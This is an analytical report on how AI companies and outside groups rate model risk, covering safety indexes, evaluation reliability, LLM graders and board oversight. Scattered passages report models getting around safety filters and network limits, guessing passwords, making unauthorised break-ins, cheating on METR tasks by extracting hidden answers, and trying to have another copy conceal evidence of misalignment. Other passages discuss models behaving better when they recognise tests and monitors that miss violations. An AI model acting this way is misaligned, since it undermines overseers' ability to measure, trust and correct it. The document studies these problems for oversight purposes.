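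The levels in the table describe a model's capability, without accounting for the filters, access controls and security that the company puts around it. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, for example, but considers the remaining catastrophic risk from such weapons "low but still not negligible" because of its safeguards. A dashboard that put OpenAI's "High" next to Anthropic's "low" would make OpenAI's model look more dangerous even if the two models were identical.

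### Ratings made as a precaution

Developers sometimes give a model a high rating because they cannot rule out that it deserves one. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. The company defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the safeguards for that level even though, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

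A finding of High would mean that the evidence showed the model had the ability, while a precautionary High means only that the evidence did not rule it out. The safeguards may be the same in both cases, but the two ratings support different conclusions about the model. A chart of when models were rated High would partly record when OpenAI could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, which could be months before a model had it. A company that tested less thoroughly might have to make more precautionary ratings, even if its models were less capable.

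Anthropic's wording shows how easily the distinction can get lost. In July it wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model had passed CB-1. It treated Opus 5 as having done so because it had "conservatively treated" weaker models that way. It then wrote that it judged the model to have CB-1 capabilities in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. Three weeks later, for Opus 5.5, it went back to "treat". The change of verb may reflect a difference in the evidence or just a different writer.

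A company that gives a model a rating as a precaution may never determine whether the model meets it. Anthropic notes that once the necessary safeguards are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold, so its reports may discuss the question in less detail. This saves effort for harder questions, but it leaves the public without a clear record of what models can do.

Precaution is also applied selectively. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, yet it did not assign that rating as a precaution. One likely reason is that the CB-1 safeguards were already running, while a CB-2 rating could have required new ones. A dashboard could make these choices visible by giving the reason beside each rating, such as "High, not ruled out" or "High, demonstrated".

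### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

On 24 July 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low". On 22 September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the risk from misalignment as "low". The newer model was probably not more dangerous, though someone comparing the two cards might conclude that it was.

Anthropic's July and September ratings concern nearly the same risk. The July rating was for the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions by its models would substantially enable. The September rating was for the risk of "catastrophic harm from misalignment". Catastrophic harm is, if anything, the narrower category, so the new wording does not explain why the September rating was worse. Anthropic also treats the ratings as steps on one scale, writing on 1 September that it now assessed the risk as "low rather than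 very low".

Both ratings describe Anthropic's models as a group more than the individual model a system card covers. Each system card explains how a new model changes the company's view of the risk. The full argument is in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which come out less often and cover all its models at the time. The "low" rating for Opus 5.5 came from the August *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published before releasing the model.

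In July, Anthropic's evidence was mostly about behaviour. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most measures of alignment. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored inside the company, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. An intermediate version that had accidentally lost access to one service tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic thought the model was trying to finish its users' tasks in such cases and had no goal of its own. Anthropic found no sign that the model was hiding its abilities or evading oversight.

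Six days later, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests. On 4 August, AISI reported a fourth, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it changed the rating that month. Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty".

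Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026). Its "low" rating is therefore evidence that Anthropic had become less sure of its safety argument, but not that Opus 5.5 behaves worse than Opus 5. Anthropic would probably also choose "low" for Opus 5 if it rated that model again.

Greater uncertainty is a legitimate reason to raise a risk rating. Suppose a company thinks there is a 95% chance that the risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and a 5% chance that its argument is flawed and the risk is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 1,700. If an incident raises the chance of a flaw to 20%, the average becomes about 1 in 480. The risk is now 3.5 times as high, even though the company's best guess is still 1 in 10,000. (All these figures are invented.)

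According to thezvi, Anthropic took the main claims in its report to imply a "very low" risk but chose "low" out of caution. thezvi agrees with "low" but thinks the claims didn't support "very low", because one of them is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and the total risk can't be lower than that. thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour as reliably as it claims, because the company found the three break-ins only when it searched old records after events at OpenAI.

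Much can change while a rating stays the same, as Anthropic's earlier reports show. Anthropic first used "very low" for this kind of risk in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It used the phrase again for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and for Claude Sonnet 5 in that model's *System Card* in June (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
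|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Models covered by the Risk Report | Low |
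| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

A dashboard that showed only the main word of each rating would miss the increase in April, which Anthropic linked to the model itself. It would show no change until a jump in August, which came from doubts about the evidence.

Outside reviewers had already questioned Anthropic's use of "very low". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gave that rating to the risk that its models would automate research in dangerous ways. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly criticizes that model's alignment rating, because some of the tests may not measure what they are meant to, the model may have known it was being tested, and the AI models judging it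 were very similar to it.

### How people read words for probability

Anthropic gives no probability for "very low" in Opus 5's system card, so readers have to guess one. Research on similar words suggests that their guesses would vary a lot.

In 1951, Sherman Kent's office at the US Central Intelligence Agency warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80% (*Words of Estimative Probability*, 1964).

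The US intelligence community and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have since given such words numeric meanings. Their scales differ, as these examples show.

| Phrase | US intelligence community | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

Readers may not interpret a term according to its official definition. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought the IPCC's sentences conveyed. Their answers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the IPCC did. Their answers were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numeric range beside the word.

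These experiments tested words for probability. A phrase like "low risk" is probably harder to interpret, because it combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A 1% chance of a catastrophe, for example, is not a low risk, even though 1% is a low probability.

Differences in interpretation can grow when an argument combines several such words. In its August report, Anthropic claims that severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" to have gone undetected, and that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the resulting catastrophic harm. Suppose two readers accept both claims and take "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance that the safeguards work. If the first takes "very unlikely" to mean 1%, the chance that this misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 0.4%. If the second takes it to mean 20%, the chance is 8%, 20 times as high.

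AI companies could not use the intelligence community's or the IPCC's numeric scale unchanged, because the lowest bands, 1–5% and 0–1% respectively, are too broad for catastrophic risks. The US aviation standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is far below both. A scale for catastrophic AI risk would need separate words for 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

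The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding separately from the probability of an outcome, a practice that would be easier to adopt. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. In August, Anthropic used a single word for both. With two ratings, Anthropic could have reported that its central estimate of the risk was still very low but that its confidence had fallen.

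### Where risk matrices go wrong

Many organisations rate risks with a matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating or colour. Matrices are popular in board papers because they look orderly and fit on one page, but they can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose an organisation measures probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each into low, medium and high at one third and two thirds. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the severity.

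| Risk | Probability | Severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 (low) | 0.65 (medium) | 0.195 |
| B | 0.35 (medium) | 0.35 (medium) | 0.1225 |

*All figures are invented.*

The matrix ranks A below B because both have medium severity and A is in the lower probability band. But A's expected loss is about 60% higher than B's. A's probability and severity are both just below the next band up, which the matrix doesn't show.

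In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox found that typical risk matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. They can be worse than random guessing when more probable risks tend to be less severe. This is a serious drawback for AI companies, because their common failures, such as wrong answers, tend to be mild, while the worst would be rare.

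A matrix can also give the same rating to very different risks. In the example's lowest cell, one risk might have a probability and severity of 0.01 each, and another 0.33 each. The second risk's expected loss would be more than 1,000 times as high. Adding more bands would reduce these errors but not remove them.

Safety frameworks avoid part of the problem because their thresholds usually cover only severe harm, so a trivial risk cannot get a high rating by being common. But nearly identical scores can still fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 on one virology exercise as notable, so Opus 5's score of 0.802 qualifies, while 0.798 would not. This matters little if the company publishes the score and treats it as one piece of evidence, but it matters more if a dashboard shows only whether the model crossed the threshold.

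### When a word is better than a number

For many AI risks, nobody has a defensible probability to use in place of a vague word. No AI model has caused the kind of catastrophe that Anthropic's misalignment rating concerns, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. A company could ask experts to estimate the probability of each step in a scenario, multiply the estimates and report a 0.37% chance of disaster. But such a precise figure would make a series of guesses look like a measurement, and readers might compare it with another company's 0.41%, which was based on different guesses.

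A rating such as "low" can mislead less when the developer publishes its reasons. METR and thezvi could challenge Anthropic's ratings without first agreeing on a probability, because the company had set out its argument in detail. Microsoft defends its descriptive thresholds on similar grounds, saying they give it flexibility while understanding of AI risk is still developing. This defence does not apply to a rating published without reasons, because readers then have no number to check or argument to dispute.

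Ratings in words also make it harder to prove a company wrong. If Anthropic rates a risk "low" and the harm occurs, the company can reply that unlikely things sometimes happen. Numeric forecasts are easier to score, at least when there are many. A company could therefore keep rating the risk of catastrophe in words but publish numeric forecasts for more frequent events, such as how many times its models will break out of a test environment in the next six months. If it expected two and there were ten, readers would have reason to doubt its "low" rating as well.

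Experts can also give a range without claiming more precision than they have. If they believe the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, a company can publish that range beside the word "low". Readers would then see how uncertain the experts are, and some might decide that a risk close to 1 in 100 is not low.

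## How reliable are the ratings?

Ratings of AI companies and models are consistent enough to separate the strongest from the weakest, but a change of one letter grade or a few percentage points often means very little. A rating is unreliable if another rater might disagree with it or a second attempt might give a different result. More raters or more test runs can reduce these problems. Raters might also get the same result every time and still learn little about the danger, which is a failure of validity that repetition cannot fix.

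### When 90% agreement is weak

Suppose two experts independently rate 20 AI systems as "low" or "high" risk. Each expert rates 18 systems low and two high, and they agree on 18 of the 20.

| | Expert B: low | Expert B: high |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: low | 17 | 1 |
| Expert A: high | 1 | 1 |

*All figures are invented.*

Agreement of 90% sounds impressive, but two people who call nearly everything low will agree most of the time whatever they know about the systems. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. If the experts handed out their ratings at random in the same proportions, both would call a system low 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would call it high 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). They would therefore agree on 82% of systems by chance. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

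κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value is low here because the experts agreed on only one of the three systems that at least one of them rated high. If each had rated ten systems low and ten high, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

Kappa is unstable when one of the ratings is rare. It would have been 1 if the experts had rated the same two systems high, and −0.11, slightly worse than chance, if their two pairs had not overlapped. A study of 20 systems, only a few of them dangerous, can't establish much about how well experts agree on danger.

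Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious. For letter grades, researchers can use a weighted version, which treats a disagreement between an A and an F as more serious than one between a C and a C+. Neither version shows whether the raters are right, because two experts who rely on the same misleading system card could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

### The AI Safety Index

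The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five completed. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators, such as whether a company runs human uplift trials or protects whistleblowers.

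Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain, although not every expert graded every domain. The indicators had no fixed weights, so one reviewer could judge current harms mainly on benchmark scores while another gave more weight to military contracts. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

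The table compares the results with those in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025). The last column shows the grade each company would have received in July if the institute had rounded to the nearest letter.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026, nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ |
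| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | D- |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 (F) | F |

OpenAI scored 2.28 and got a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. Its score had fallen by only 0.03 since December, but that was enough to lower its grade. Google DeepMind also got a C, with a score 0.27 lower than OpenAI's. Rounding to the nearest letter would be just as defensible as rounding down, and it would change six of the nine grades. The index's table gives OpenAI a C, but the text above the table gives it a C+ for the same score.

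The letter grades are even more misleading over a longer period. OpenAI had scored 2.10, also a C, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Over the three editions, its grade went from C to C+ and back to C, even though it kept most of the gain in its score.

A few different grades could have reversed the latest change. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, OpenAI's score would be an average of 42 grades, and raising about three of them from C to C+ would have lifted the score to 2.3. If only three reviewers had graded each domain, raising two grades would have been enough.

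The institute also added two indicators between the editions, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Both belong to the current harms category, where OpenAI's grade rose from C- to C, so there is no sign that they caused the fall, though that grade might have risen further without them. OpenAI lost ground in risk assessment (B to C+), governance (C+ to C) and information sharing (B to B-). Two reviewers also left the panel and one joined. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+ too, which could mean that both companies' practices got worse or that the new panel was stricter. We can't tell which from a difference of 0.03.

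xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large to be an effect of rounding. Its biggest losses were in governance (D to F) and information sharing (C to D), which depend heavily on what a company discloses. xAI did not complete the survey this time, after doing so in December, and completing the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. So the lower score shows that xAI told outsiders less, and it may or may not also show that xAI became less careful. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

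The reviewers differed in how they treated missing information. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Two reviewers can grade the same evidence differently if one counts missing information against a company and the other treats it as neutral.

Outsiders cannot tell how often this happened, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank about companies they deal with professionally. But it also prevents outsiders from distinguishing a C that every reviewer gave from a C that averages an A and an F, or from calculating a kappa to measure agreement between reviewers.

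### Three rankings of the same companies

Readers can check a ranking without seeing the individual grades by comparing it with other people's rankings. One is SaferAI's assessment of 12 safety frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Another is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of that index, published in December. All three rankings cover five of the same companies, which the table ranks from first to fifth.

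| Company | Safety frameworks (SaferAI) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (34%) | 1st (2.66) | 1st |
| OpenAI | 2nd (33%) | 2nd (2.28) | 3rd |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 4th (20%) | 3rd (2.01) | 2nd |
| Meta | 3rd (21%) | 4th (1.32) | 4th |
| xAI | 5th (16%) | 5th (0.65) | 5th (14 out of 100) |

The ratings agree well. Anthropic comes first and xAI last on every list, and the lists disagree only about the companies in between. SaferAI puts Meta above Google DeepMind by one percentage point, which is too little to count as a real disagreement when the scoring involves so much judgement.

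The three lists are not independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence for the safety frameworks domain, although the institute's own reviewers decided the grades. All three projects also rely heavily on what companies publish, so they might all overrate a company that wrote an excellent policy and ignored it.

The differences are larger outside these five companies, mainly because the projects measure different things. SaferAI scores what a company promises in its framework. The Transparency Index scores what a company discloses on 100 indicators, including its training data, water consumption and largest government contracts, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a dangerous practice. IBM leads the Transparency Index with 95 points, but the other two projects don't rate it. DeepSeek is in the index's middle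 group, just above Meta, but fails the AI Safety Index because it has published no safety framework and little about its risk assessments.

The effort a company puts into the Transparency Index also affects its score. Wan and colleagues point out that companies that prepared their own reports and discussed their scores with the researchers did considerably better. OpenAI and Google both prepared reports, while the researchers had to compile one for Anthropic. Anthropic still got credit for nearly everything OpenAI got credit for, and more, so effort spent on the index probably doesn't explain its lead over OpenAI.

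The rankings also date from different times. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the Transparency Index scored OpenAI on o3 and xAI on Grok 3. Newer models had replaced both well before July 2026. SaferAI has updated its ratings since the assessment in the table. A company's position could differ between the lists because it changed its practices between assessments.

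The Transparency Index's scores are also hard to compare across years. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers also rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Part of the decline is real, because some companies stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. To measure that part, someone would have to compare the same companies' scores in both years on the indicators that didn't change.

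### One model, three results

A test's result can depend heavily on the scoring rule. METR tries to measure a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, expressed in hours of a skilled person's work. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR counted such attempts.

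| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard method is to count a cheat as a failure, which makes sense if the aim is to learn what the model achieves by legitimate means. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so this method can understate its ability. Leaving out the cheats avoids guessing, but METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting cheats as successes is hard to defend as a measure of software engineering, though finding a way around the rules is also a worrying skill.

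METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, it would be far ahead of both, so a dashboard that showed only one figure could have supported either conclusion.

The confidence interval for the first rule, 5 to 40 hours, excludes both of the other estimates because it reflects only the uncertainty that remains once METR has chosen the rule. Someone who saw "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" on a chart would reasonably but wrongly have ruled out 71 hours.

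Repeating the test might not give the same result either. METR believes the amount of cheating also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so clearer instructions might have brought the three figures closer together.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI rated the model lower still, below High, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Because METR could not rely on its time-horizon measurement, it based its judgement on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, which made the judgement more dependent on the company.

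OpenAI also had the right to review METR's text before publication. METR reports that the review changed none of its findings, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### AI models as graders

Autograders agree with people more on some tasks than on others. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared GPT-4's choices with those of human experts on which of two chatbot answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. If each answer was equally likely to win, those figures correspond to kappas of 0.70 and 0.62. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a substitute for an expert as another expert.

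Safety grading can be less dependable. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) tested AI judges that sort answers into safe and harmful. Changing the style of the answers raised the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. When the researchers altered answers to fool the judges, some judges rated every harmful answer as safe. Today's graders may be better, but the style result is a particular concern for dashboards because different companies' models write in different styles. One model could look safer than another just because the grader misses more of its harmful answers when they are written in an unfamiliar style.

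As with monitors, a grader's false alarms can outnumber its correct flags when unsafe answers are rare. For example, a grader that catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would on average produce more false alarms than correct flags if fewer than 1% of answers were unsafe.

| True share of unsafe answers | Share the grader reports |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% |

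*All figures are invented.*

If a developer cut its true rate of unsafe answers from 1% to 0.1%, its published rate would fall by less than half, and nearly all the answers still marked unsafe would be the grader's mistakes. At a true rate of 1%, this grader would be right about 99% of the time, but its kappa against a perfect human grader would be only about 0.62. A developer can correct the published rate by having people check random samples of both the answers the grader marked unsafe and those it passed.

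Models can also be biased when they grade their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could score their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. The better the researchers trained a model to recognise its own writing, the more it favoured that writing.

Judging summaries is very different from judging safety, so the study doesn't show how large the bias would be on a dashboard. It is still a reason for caution about figures such as Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which relies on ratings by Claude models. The bias could also work in a company's favour without anyone intending it. If a new model and its grader come from the same family, they may fail to recognise the same problems, and the grader will then pass answers that the model should not have given. Using a competitor's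 model as a second grader would be a cheap check, although models from different companies may also miss some of the same problems.

### When a model recognises the test

Agreement between graders cannot reveal whether evaluation awareness has made the ratings less valid. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and every grader will then correctly record the good behaviour.

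Models were already fairly good at telling tests from real use in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have told them apart about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. More capable models have come out since, and in June 2026 METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment.

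There is good evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as hiding information from its user. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they reported that the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less likely, and they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising more of the tests.

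An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect on a rating could be. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves one time in ten in the other 20%. The measured misbehaviour rate will be 2%. In real use, if the model never mistakes real use for a test, the rate will be 10%. Repeating the test will give 2% again, so the indicator is highly reliable even though it understates the real rate by a factor of five.

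A model that thinks a simulation is a game may attempt things it would not try on a real system, so AISI's figure for GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks could be too high as well as too low. On capability tests, awareness of being tested is mainly a problem if a model has a reason to hide what it can do, because underperforming on purpose would make it look safer than it is.

Monitoring in real use is the natural backup for tests that a model can recognise, but it has weaknesses of its own. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, for example. When that happens, incident counts from before and after are no longer comparable. Suppose monitors catch 90% of one model's 100 violations and 60% of its successor's 120. The count drops from 90 to 72 even though the successor behaves worse. (These figures are invented too.)

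OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deceive people or get around restrictions, including an attempt to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found some reassurance in OpenAI's discovery of these incidents, which it took as a sign that the company would probably notice something worse. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks an outside tester can't determine whether they have through an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because that takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

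The argument is reasonable, but it leaves the indicator hard to interpret when the count is low. A high count of bad behaviour is bad news, but a low count may mean either that little occurred or that the monitors missed it, which would be worse. Readers can only tell which if they also know how much the monitors would catch, for example from tests with staged violations.

### What makes ratings more reliable?

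Raters agree more when they have detailed written rubrics. In *The use of scoring rubrics* (2007), Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies, mostly from education, and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are specific to the topic and come with examples or rater training. They also found that a rubric does not by itself make a judgement valid.

The Transparency Index follows this advice. For each indicator, the researchers wrote a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. The AI Safety Index gives reviewers a grading scale but lets them decide how much each indicator matters. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this freedom makes grades less consistent, but it also lets reviewers respond to problems that nobody foresaw when writing the instructions, which is valuable in a field that changes this quickly. The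 institute could still ask each reviewer to record the weights they chose.

Averaging the scores of several blind raters cancels out some of their individual quirks. If one rater's reliability is r, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.5, three raters would reach 0.75 and seven would reach about 0.88. The formula assumes that the raters work independently and make unrelated mistakes, so the average of seven experts who share an assumption, or who talk before grading, is less reliable than it predicts.

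Where possible, raters should also not know whose work they are judging. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a computer science conference, in which reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities and companies. A company's identity would be difficult to hide from someone reading its safety framework, but a model's identity is easy to hide from people grading its answers and should almost always be hidden.

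Publishing how much raters disagree stops readers from making too much of small differences in ratings, though it doesn't reduce the disagreement. The Future of Life Institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers. The reasons Stelling and colleagues published for their scores are also useful, but they don't show how closely a second team would have agreed.

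METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is the best example of why publishing the spread of results is useful. METR could have reported only the 11.3 hours its standard method gave. Because it published all three results, readers learned that the scoring rule affected the estimate more than sampling error did. There is less direct evidence that readers use such information well, although experiments with the IPCC's verbal probabilities suggest that putting a numeric range beside a word helps.

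A single test run can be badly unrepresentative. For example, Claude Opus 5's two attempts at Anthropic's protein-design test differed greatly. If runs are independent, the random error in their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so averaging four runs halves it. Developers run the most realistic tests the fewest times, probably because long agent tasks are expensive to repeat.

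Varying the task's wording between runs also helps, because METR suspects that wording influenced how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and identical runs would not reveal that source of error. More runs of any kind would probably have narrowed METR's confidence intervals, but they would not have settled whether a cheat counts as a success.

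## Which measures does a board need?

A board needs a few measures that show how close the company's models are to dangerous capabilities, whether the safeguards against those capabilities work, and where staff have departed from the rules. Some of this information has to come from people management doesn't control. Six companies have promised the US government that a board committee will oversee AI safety, but they have not agreed on what the committee should see.

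### What the six companies promised

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with President Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to computer systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor each check that the monitoring works, and both report to an independent board committee that oversees the monitoring and the checks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary.

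The committee is also supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. But the accord lists no measures, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies no common auditor or single testing method either. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, compared the new processes to the financial controls of large companies, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). The comparison fits the reporting lines but not the content, because directors who read a company's accounts can rely on standard definitions of profit and debt, and AI safety has no equivalent definitions.

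In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. An auditor who starts in late December will have little to report by then. The meetings are meant to review compliance with the accord, and a company could comply without setting any thresholds.

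### The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2024, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee that included its chief executive, Sam Altman, and could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). That September, OpenAI announced an independent committee without Altman, led by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder reported that this committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with a safety concern.

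The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that require safety and security decisions to come before financial considerations. Kolter is not on OpenAI Group's board, but he may attend all its meetings and see the information it gets about safety decisions, according to Fortune (2025).

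Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, describes the committee's power as an effective right of approval that includes halting a release. Kolter testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee made these requests.

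Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job properly. The committee's members are all part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the time, every Foundation director except Kolter was also on the company's board. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who advises the US government's AI testing centre. He has joined the committee and will be only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

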